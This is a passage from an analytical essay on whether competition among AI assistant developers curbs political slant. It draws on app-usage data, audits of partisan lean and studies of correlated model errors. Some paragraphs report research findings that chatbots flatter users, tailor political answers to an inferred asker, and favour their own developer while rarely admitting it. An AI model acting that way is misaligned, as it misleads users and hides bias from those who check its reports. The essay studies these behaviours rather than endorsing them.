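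These percentages make the departures sound larger than they were. Lee doesn't say how many people uninstalled the app, and ChatGPT's daily US app users were only 2% below the previous week's level, though visits to its website fell by 17%. Similarweb's download counts, reported by Digiday, were also better for OpenAI, with 312,210 for ChatGPT on 1 March, slightly more than the day before, and 185,510 for Claude. A group called QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had left, they would have been under 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran from 3 to 6 March, 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude.

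ChatGPT was soon back at the top of Apple's chart, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash short-lived. For Claude, though, the gain lasted well beyond the headlines. Apptopia's monthly briefs, including Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for April, give these shares of daily US app users:

| 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
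| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| July | n/a | 16.6% |
| August | n/a | 14.4% |

The last two rows somewhat understate Claude's rise because they include Meta AI, which the earlier rows leave out. Apptopia reported that by August, Claude's monthly downloads were 57% below their March peak.

The ChatGPT column is weaker evidence of discipline. ChatGPT's share fell by 3.3 points from January to February, before the Pentagon deal could have had much effect, and by another 3.3 points from February to March, so these monthly figures don't show that the boycott sped up its decline. Apptopia had already recorded a fall from 57% to 42% between August and February, mostly to Gemini's benefit.

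Most of Claude's new users seem to have added it to the assistants they already used. Between January and May, the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% to 65.8%, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT. This weakens the case that competition disciplines developers by drawing users away from a slanted assistant, but it makes it slightly easier for users to notice and correct for a slant, because more of them have two assistants to compare.

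Claude's growth had other causes. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, had already lifted the Claude app from 42nd place into the top ten. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing memories, which removed one reason to stay with a rival. (Portability rules could require every provider to allow this.) Some users who left ChatGPT objected more broadly to OpenAI's politics. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, they cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump.

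OpenAI quickly changed the agreement. The original terms, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company announced new language that forbids intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially purchased data such as phone location records. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that nobody had yet formally signed the changes.

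Employees as well as customers may have pushed OpenAI to renegotiate. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that one of the company's researchers said publicly that the deal wasn't worth it. A company that competes fiercely for researchers may fear losing them more than it fears a weekend of poor App Store results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in a memo to staff that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which he could have meant for employees or customers. OpenAI also kept the contract. Lawyers questioned how enforceable the new limits were, and one who welcomed them noted that they did not cover autonomous weapons.

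The episode shows that public anger can make a developer revise a political decision within three days. But people were angry about a contract, and ChatGPT's answers had not changed. Newspapers had reported what OpenAI did, and a well-known competitor had just refused similar work and suffered badly for it, which gave people an obvious place to go. A slant in answers about immigration would have neither the publicity nor the obvious alternative. Users would have to find out about it, most likely from an audit, and then agree that it was a slant. The closest equivalent would be a leaked instruction telling an assistant to favour one party. If that happened to a large provider, the Pentagon episode suggests that people would react sharply for a week or two, whichever rival looked clean would make a lasting gain, and the market leader would keep most of its users.

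### What switching rewards

Even attentive users who switched assistants freely would reward only what they like, and recent experiments reviewed in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) give good reason to think they like agreement. Myra Cheng's team found in 2026 that sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree too readily, endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people do when judging the same situation. Users still preferred these chatbots to less agreeable ones and trusted them more. Users also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Sharma and colleagues found separately that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them towards false beliefs or actions that conflicted with their own values.

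Some of this evidence concerns personal disputes, where people may want more sympathy than they would when asking about the budget deficit. It also measures what people say they prefer after a conversation, and they might still leave an assistant after months of flattery. But if the preference extends to politics, competition will favour assistants that confirm users' views over accurate ones, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers.

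*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes two events from 2025 that show both sides of this preference. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that many users called it unusable, and the company withdrew the update after a week. Later that year OpenAI launched GPT-5, which made fewer factual errors, but users complained that it lacked the warmth of GPT-4o, to which they had become attached. Altman first brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

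OpenAI gave way to complaints both times, so developers do respond to complaints about qualities that users notice in every conversation. Users wanted opposite changes in the two cases, which suggests that people want a fair amount of agreement as long as it isn't embarrassing. They would probably accept a subtle political slant in their own direction.

### Political sorting between assistants

If people prefer agreement, they may also choose an assistant by its politics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two neutral assistants each have 25 liberal and 25 conservative users, and one of them moves to the right. Five of its liberal users leave for the rival, and five of the rival's conservative users switch to it. Both assistants still have 50 users, so neither developer has lost market share. But the assistant that moved now has an audience that is 60% conservative, while its rival's is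 60% liberal. If the developers train their next models on ratings from their own users, the two models are likely to move further apart politically.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) studies a loop in which each audience influences its model through feedback and each model attracts its audience. It draws on an earlier experiment in which people judged answers from four AI systems and then picked one, with an incentive to choose the most accurate. Half saw the brand names and half saw neutral labels. The experiment measured how much Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed and how often people stuck with their previous choice. The researchers also trained identical models on feedback from politically different audiences to see how far that alone could separate them. In a simulation of the full loop, sorting and feedback were enough to drive the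 models apart, but nobody has yet observed the full loop in the market.

Evidence that people already choose assistants by party is patchy. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that among American campaign professionals, Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and hardly anyone but Republicans used Grok. Ordinary voters may care much less than people who work in politics. Axios (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic within one point of each other in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. The president had called Anthropic a radical left company less than three months earlier. If most voters chose assistants by party, one would expect a wider gap.

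Differences in AI use between the parties can also have nonpolitical causes. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least weekly, but Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that the gap disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation. Claude is popular with programmers, and its users are younger and richer than those of ChatGPT and Gemini, though the income gap with ChatGPT is small. These traits might explain some of its users' apparent political lean.

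Sorting would limit how many people a slanted assistant could win over, because most of its users, like a partisan newspaper's readers, would already agree with it. The assistant could still make them more certain of their views or more likely to vote. Sorting would also keep competition from correcting the slant, because the people who most needed to hear a rival's answer would be using the assistant least likely to give it.

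### Leaving over perceived bias

Some users can tell when an assistant leans against them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two studies that paired people with chatbots built to lean left or right. Most participants identified the lean correctly, and they felt politically closer to a bot from their own side. The difference was moderate. The published effect size implies that a random participant with an opposing bot has about a 65% chance of feeling further from the bot than a random participant with a like-minded one, where 50% would mean no difference. Commercial assistants are usually subtler than these bots.

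The nearest thing to evidence that people act on such perceptions comes from Grok's users. Awan and colleagues asked users why they had adopted each assistant. ChatGPT's users stood out for citing its interface, Claude's for citing the quality of its answers, and Grok's for citing its content policy. Of the six respondents who had switched to Grok as their main assistant, five came from ChatGPT. Content filtering was also among the most common frustrations with every assistant. But six people is a tiny sample, and the survey item combined censorship with content policy in general, so someone who wants violent fiction or rude jokes would give the same answer as someone who thinks ChatGPT is unfair to conservatives.

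If such users exist in large numbers, few of them have made Grok their main assistant. In Zou's survey, 20% of users had tried Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% relied on it for most of their tasks. About one in eleven of Grok's users relied mainly on it, compared with two in three of ChatGPT's. People may go to Grok for a political second opinion and do everything else elsewhere, which would help correct for slant, but Zou didn't ask about politics.

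Grok's usage also doesn't suggest that a known slant drives many people away. Its share of daily US app users rose from 8% in September 2025 to over 15% in February 2026, well after the press had reported the July edits to its instructions. Its share then fell to 8.7% by June, mostly because casual users left, and more of those who remained were also using ChatGPT or Claude. Apptopia has no data on why users made these changes. In August, Grok's daily users rose for the first time since February, after xAI released a new version that it promoted for long-running agents.

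## Whether different developers' models give independent answers

A second assistant can correct the first only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Answers are correlated when different models lean the same way or err together more often than they would by chance. The evidence suggests that correlation is common, but its strength varies a lot with the subject, the language and the way researchers ask.

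### Six assistants before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most recent tests, run shortly before Sweden voted in September. The researchers collected 107 policy proposals, such as an aviation tax, mostly from online quizzes that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media captions, and gave these in Swedish to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Another AI model scored each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments in favour). The researchers treated a model's average score across all the tasks as its position on that proposal.

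To test independence, they correlated the 107 positions of each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of positions rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means one set doesn't help predict the other. Each model's average correlation with the other five was 0.82 for Claude and Gemini, 0.81 for DeepSeek, 0.79 for Mistral, 0.77 for GPT and 0.63 for Grok.

GPT stood out mainly for its caution. On 77 of the proposals, most of its texts were neutral or balanced, compared with 9 for Grok. Grok stood out more for its political positions. It supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), which the others supported (+0.83), and it was much more favourable to deporting people for minor offences. A Swede who checked Claude's answer on migration against Grok's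 would often learn something that she wouldn't learn by checking it against Gemini's.

These correlations probably overstate how much the models agree about politics. The supposedly neutral prompts included requests such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok leaned towards repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79) while also supporting a third legal gender. They were evidently following the prompts' wording to some extent, and if some proposals tend to get more support because of how they are worded, every model will show the same pattern. The scores also came from a single Google model, and human coders had not finished checking a sample of them.

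### When people judge the slant

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used human judges instead. They took 200 real questions from Reddit about 20 divisive American issues, some of them angrily worded, and had 7,434 Americans rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If an answer is slanted, people on one side of the issue should approve of it more than people on the other. The scores run from 0 to 1:

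| Model | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Four of the five developers' models leaned liberal on average. Grok had almost no average lean, but its answers varied by issue. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other models were not liberal on every issue either. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the models' answers pleased conservatives more.

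An earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall covered many more models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that the models came from eight companies, and that on 18 of the 30 questions people thought nearly all of them leaned left. So people saw different amounts of slant in the eight companies' models, but mostly in the same direction. Perceived slant is an imperfect measure, though, because people may see a slant in an accurate statement they dislike.

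An AI judge that scores every model and consistently misreads some kinds of answer will make the models look more alike than they are. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three AI judges. They put between 70% and 78% of open-weight models' answers in the same category (for, against or neutral), but only 40% to 58% of answers from closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three judges agreed closely overall but least on Russia and Ukraine, and DeepSeek's judge differed from the other two most often. Using judges from several developers helps, as does having people check them.

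### Quizzes, open answers and refusals

Most older audits gave models a political quiz with fixed answer choices. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes one that gave 26 models three such quizzes, and 96.3% of the results fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. Quizzes may exaggerate this apparent agreement among models.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave several political quizzes to six models from five developers, changing only what the asker said about themselves. With no such introduction, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of 500 partisan survey questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When the researchers asked which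 answer the unidentified asker wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, and they mostly described the asker as a researcher or pollster. Some of the agreement between models in older audits may therefore come from their inferring the same kind of asker.

This isn't much comfort for a conservative who wants a second opinion, because all six models moved right once they knew the asker's politics.

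The left lean also appears in open-ended answers, but it is milder there. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included, put first and developed at most length. All eight leaned libertarian-left on all three measures, with Grok 4 closest to the baseline. On economic issues, GPT-4o began with a left-wing argument 61% of the time, compared with 52% for Grok 4. The three measures ranked the models similarly but not identically, so whether one model appears more slanted than another may depend on which measure is used.

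More concrete questions can change the result too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested the same models on a Swiss voter questionnaire and on questions from real Swiss referendums. According to Timoneda's summary, most models leaned left on the questionnaire but voted like moderates in 48 referendums. Referendum questions are probably closer than the questionnaire to what voters ask an assistant.

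Whether models appear to agree can depend on how refusals are scored. When Timoneda's scripted users asked for a view on abortion, GPT declined to take a position in only 7% of its answers, while the other five systems declined in 76% to 100%. Counting refusals as moderate answers makes those five look balanced and much alike. But among only the answers that took a side, Mistral's averages for different kinds of user run from 6.7 to 8.4 and Grok's from 0.1 to 4.1, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. These averages are rough because they come from a small minority of conversations, but Mistral's lean towards legal abortion and Grok's lean against it. In the Swedish test, fewer than 1% of texts were refusals, presumably because a model can write a speech without claiming to believe it.

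### Where developers differ

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked popular models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then examined the moral judgements in the descriptions, rather than asking the models for opinions. These judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and between American models from different companies, especially on progressive values. The same model's judgements also changed with the language of the prompt.

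Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, compared how much the developer and the language affect a model's answers. They paired each statement about tensions between the United States and China with its reverse, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero. The Swedish test would have been better with this control. The developer's home country, the language and the topic affected the answers about equally. Every model, including the American ones, was more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English.

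The evidence on Taiwan is similar. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found that 15 of 17 models answered questions about the island's sovereignty differently in Chinese and in English. The problems were worst in models from China. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the question, but the result fits the other evidence. Someone who checks a Mandarin answer by asking a second model in Mandarin may miss a slant that they would have noticed by asking the first model again in English.

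Chinese developers' models seem to give independent answers mainly about China. *IssueBench* (2025), on which Bruinsma and colleagues modelled their test, had eight models from four developers write about 212 issues in English. The developers' models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was much less critical than the others. On the remaining issues, Qwen was very similar to its American rivals. DeepSeek was also close to Claude and Gemini on Swedish domestic politics. Government pressure may well explain the difference on China, and independent answers are not necessarily reliable.

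*IssueBench* calls the models' biases "strikingly similar", which may be a little too strong. On its scale, where 0 means identical and 1 completely different, the least similar pair of models scored 0.02. But two models would also score 0.02 on an issue if one wrote supportive texts 58% of the time and the other 42%, with the rest critical. Voters might well notice that difference if the issue were on the ballot. The models' shared partisan lean is clearer. On 17 of 20 issues with comparable polling, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

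Models can also mostly agree about a foreign conflict. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models reacted to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, using multiple-choice questions and open replies. Most models supported the posts of Ukrainian politicians and opposed those of Russia's ruling party.

### Telling shared errors from shared knowledge

Models may also agree because they are right. In Timoneda's test, five of the six systems kept their positions on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed, and more variety there would be undesirable. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related point about hiring and lending, where critics warn against everybody using one algorithm. They note that algorithms could reduce bias and make decisions more consistent, and they doubt that sharing one makes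 the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

Separating shared errors from shared knowledge requires questions with known answers. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Independence is better measured by how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which in this example is 10% of the time. If that rate were 50%, comparing the two models' answers would miss half of the first one's mistakes.

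*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. As developers improve their models, the remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch by comparing answers from different companies' models.

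Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a stricter one. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli then simulated models that made independent mistakes but found the same items hard. A majority vote of the simulated models would have been right about 94% of the time, against 72% for the real ones, and shared difficulty explained only about 7% of that shortfall. The real models' majority vote was also barely better than the best single model, at 71.8%.

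Independence is harder to assess on questions without a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and compared the meanings of the answers using a standard text-similarity score. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

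Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues had no human comparison and compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that contained different ideas, 20–32% still passed the 0.8 mark that the original study used as a sign of convergence. But the original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer's team had 15 newer models write metaphors for time, 80% of the metaphors compared it to a river. This makes it plausible that models also use the same few arguments about immigration, but neither team tested that.

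Political questions are probably best split into questions of fact and questions of value. Whether rent caps have reduced building elsewhere is a question of fact, so researchers can check whether the models make the same mistakes about it. Whether cheaper rents are worth fewer new homes is a question of value. If every model gives the same answer to that, the agreement deserves more suspicion than agreement on facts, because it cannot come from a known right answer.

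### Counting independent voices

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent voices. Suppose that $n$ models all make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their average answer has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ fully independent models would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be just as informative:

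$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.6, five models count as $5/3.4\approx1.5$ independent models, and fifty count as $50/30.4\approx1.6$. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that for any positive correlation $r$, this number cannot exceed $1/r$, however many models one adds.

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 5 models | 50 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
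| 0 | 2 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The six models in the Swedish test had an average correlation of 0.77, equivalent to 1.2 independent models. Without Grok, the average correlation would be 0.85, and the other five would be equivalent to 1.1. The Swedish figures probably understate the models' independence because they use correlations between positions, and models can agree on a position for good reasons or because of the test's wording.

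The formula gives every model equal weight and assumes that all are equally error-prone. If correlations differ between pairs of models, it can use the average, but predicting what fifty models would add requires assuming that new models resemble the existing ones, which they may not. Two models whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 count as four independent ones, because they tend to err in opposite directions. One rival with a different slant can therefore add more than dozens of similar ones, much as in the market alignment condition.

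A more serious limitation is that correlation does not detect an error that is the same on every question. If five models are all one point too favourable to the left on every issue, and their remaining errors are independent, the formula counts them as five independent models even though their average is still one point too far left. Anyone assessing independence therefore has to look at the models' average lean as well as the correlation.

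If different developers' models tend to make the same errors, much of the benefit of having several developers can be lost. In the earlier voting model, five equally popular assistants each picked the better candidate 60% of the time, and the majority chose wrongly in 32% of elections. If all five instead rely on the same source and give the same answer in 60% of elections, and judge independently in the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The majority is then wrong in $0.6\times40\%+0.4\times32\%\approx37\%$ of elections, close to the 40% for a single assistant. With eleven assistants the figure is 34%, and no number of assistants could bring it below 24%.

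Individual users have little reason to preserve variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when several firms adopt the same hiring algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each of them used before. Something similar could happen to voters. Suppose voters use five independent assistants, each right 60% of the time, and then all switch to a new one that is right 62% of the time. Each voter gets slightly better advice, but the majority now chooses correctly in 62% of elections instead of 68%. If the five assistants' errors were correlated as above, however, the majority chose correctly in only 63% of elections before the switch, so losing the variety makes little difference.

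### Why the models resemble each other

Overlapping training text is the most obvious possible reason for different developers' models to give similar answers, since every developer draws heavily on the public web. Ceron and colleagues compared separate collections of training text and also followed one family of open models through training. On the same eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.91 after pre-training and at 0.93 to 0.96 after the later stages, so post-training did not move these models away from the political stances in their data.

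Experiments, including one by Waight and colleagues using Chinese state media, confirm that training text can cause a slant. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), further training on left-coded text deepened a model's existing left lean, while right-coded text erased or reversed it. One right-coded set, about music, moved the model's score on the Political Compass quiz into the right-authoritarian part. So a developer can change a model's politics without using any overtly political text. But these experiments changed one model at a time. Nobody has trained two commercial-scale models on entirely separate text to see how much less alike they would be.

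Models may also give similar answers because developers often train them on text that other models produced, which is increasingly common on the web. Jiang and colleagues mention this and shared sources of data as possible reasons for the similarities they found, but they did not test either explanation. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. The most likely explanation seems to be that the two models share an origin. If shared origins are widespread, a count of developers will overstate the number of independent sources.

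Raters and written guidelines could also make different developers' models more alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behaviour, and rules that sound uncontroversial can have political effects. *IssueBench* suggests that the models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, and it cites evidence that training a model to be truthful can also move it to the left. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which may be why Törnberg and Schimmel saw every model adapt to the conservative asker. But Bladon and Bent found that post-training usually moved models towards their developer's home country or region, so it can also make models from different countries less alike. To test the effect of raters or guidelines properly, two companies would have to swap them, and no company has published such an experiment.

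For recent events, search results may matter more than training. Two independently trained models that use the same search index will both miss a story the index leaves out and both repeat a false one it ranks first. Researchers could measure this by asking each assistant the same questions with its usual search, with no search, and with an identical set of pages. Convovo ran part of this test when it cut off Grok's web access. With search on, Grok and GPT had favoured opposite parties, so a shared index had not made them agree. But that also means a developer could make its assistant differ from its rivals, or resemble them, just by changing which pages it retrieves.

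## Pressures and interests that all the developers share

Different developers' models may also share a slant because the companies have the same interests or because one government is pressuring all of them. Rivals are little help against either kind of slant, since a company has less reason to expose a competitor's slant if it also benefits from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law making AI developers liable for harm would cost each of five equal firms $1 billion, and that slanted answers from any one of them would lower the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The slant would then be worth $10 million to each of the five firms. A rival that exposed it would restore the lost point, so it would have to win more than $10 million of business to come out ahead. In Besley and Prat's model, a newspaper that reports what the others suppress has no such loss to make up,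 because it isn't harmed if the politician loses office.

Competition still weakens the temptation somewhat. If all five firms slant their answers, they save $250 million between them, as much as a monopolist with the same users and costs would. But each firm gets only $10 million from its own slant, and it would benefit from the others' slants even if it didn't slant its own answers. If slanting drove away $20 million worth of customers per firm, each firm would lose money by doing it, while a monopolist that lost $100 million worth would still profit. Customers would leave only if they noticed the slant, however, and few would notice a mild one about liability law.

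### Where the firms' interests coincide

Copyright is probably the clearest example of a shared interest. Developers of commercial models have mostly not complied with copyright and licensing terms, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026). One US court accepted Anthropic's argument that training is fair use, though not its use of pirated books, and another ruled for Meta. Music publishers filed a new suit against Anthropic in January 2026. A voter who asks any of the big assistants whether AI companies should have to pay writers will get an answer from a product whose developer has a stake in the question. The companies presumably also want limited liability, and cheap electricity and low taxes for data centres.

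The developers' interests in AI regulation only partly coincide. In 2025, AI companies were lobbying for federal law to override state AI laws, even without adequate federal rules to replace them, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). Anthropic opposed this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that states should keep the power to set safety and transparency standards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Anthropic therefore has a reason to expose a slant in ChatGPT's answers about state laws, but no obvious reason to expose one in its answers about copyright.

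Researchers could look for a shared slant by asking each model how strictly the law should hold AI developers liable for harm, asking the same about drug makers, and putting both questions to a sample of the public. Suppose the public's support for strict liability averages 70 out of 100 for AI developers and 75 for drug makers, while the models average 50 and 72. The models are 22 points more lenient towards AI developers and the public only 5, which leaves 17 points to explain. (The public may be wrong about liability, so a panel of independent lawyers would make a useful second benchmark.)

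The same researchers would then need to ask the models about subjects on which the firms disagree, such as state AI laws. If each model's answers favor its own developer's position, commercial interest is a likely cause of the shared lean as well. Otherwise, training text that is enthusiastic about AI might be a better explanation.

No published study appears to measure how far the firms' models share a commercial slant on AI regulation, liability, copyright, energy or taxation.

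### What the nearest tests found

The closest evidence concerns careers and education. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models from nine developers to estimate salaries for real jobs. The models overestimated pay by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many students complete AI degrees and certificates, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes, so a general bias towards technology can't explain all of the overestimation.

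All 11 models leaned towards AI in both tests. Trabelsi and colleagues think the cause may be enthusiastic public writing about AI, or training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers. They did not ask about policy. Someone who overrates AI's prospects may be less willing to tax or regulate it, but that is also untested.

Other evidence doesn't fit a shared habit of protecting the industry. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered the same question. But the models' mean was lower than the researchers', at 10.2% compared with 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. It is unclear which answer the developers would prefer,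 since a high figure invites regulation but makes the technology sound powerful.

More notably, the models differed far less than the researchers did. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same range for the researchers ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed even more closely. A user who consulted several assistants could easily conclude that experts agree on about 10%, even though they disagree widely.

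The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* reports a study in which most chatbots leaned "regulatory over libertarian". This is weak evidence against a shared slant towards deregulation, because a model's answers could favour regulating banks and still be lenient towards AI companies.

Researchers have measured company-specific slant much better. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) examined how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from four of the companies treated bad news about their own developer more favourably than one would expect from how they treated other firms and how other models treated that developer. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's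 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. One answer from a DeepSeek model rejected an accusation from OpenAI as grounds for regulating DeepSeek and pointed to OpenAI's own copyright lawsuits.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found something similar in financial advice. Claude models thought an AI bubble less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and they rarely admitted the bias. GPT models showed no such favouritism, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. (The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the comparison may be unfair to it.)

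Competition can help counter this kind of slant, because a user who wants to know about a scandal at xAI can ask Claude. But Finke and Casper's method can't detect a slant that all the companies share. If every model were equally lenient toward every AI company, the overall average would rise, but each company's favouritism score would stay at zero.

### The US order against "woke AI"

A government can also give every firm the same reason to change its models' answers. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily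 see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

Trump's executive order on "woke" AI applies only to what the government buys, and it advises restraint in regulating models in the private market. But Trump publicly urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

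The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, filled in the details that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires vendors to supply their usage policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, filter settings, bias test results and details of any changes made to satisfy foreign governments. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

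The US government has considerable leverage over AI developers. It is the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, and its terms can affect how companies design their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. But the White House guidance bans no particular model and mostly requires documents. According to a critique in Lawfare, vendors can also assess their own performance, and existing contracts largely escape its requirements.

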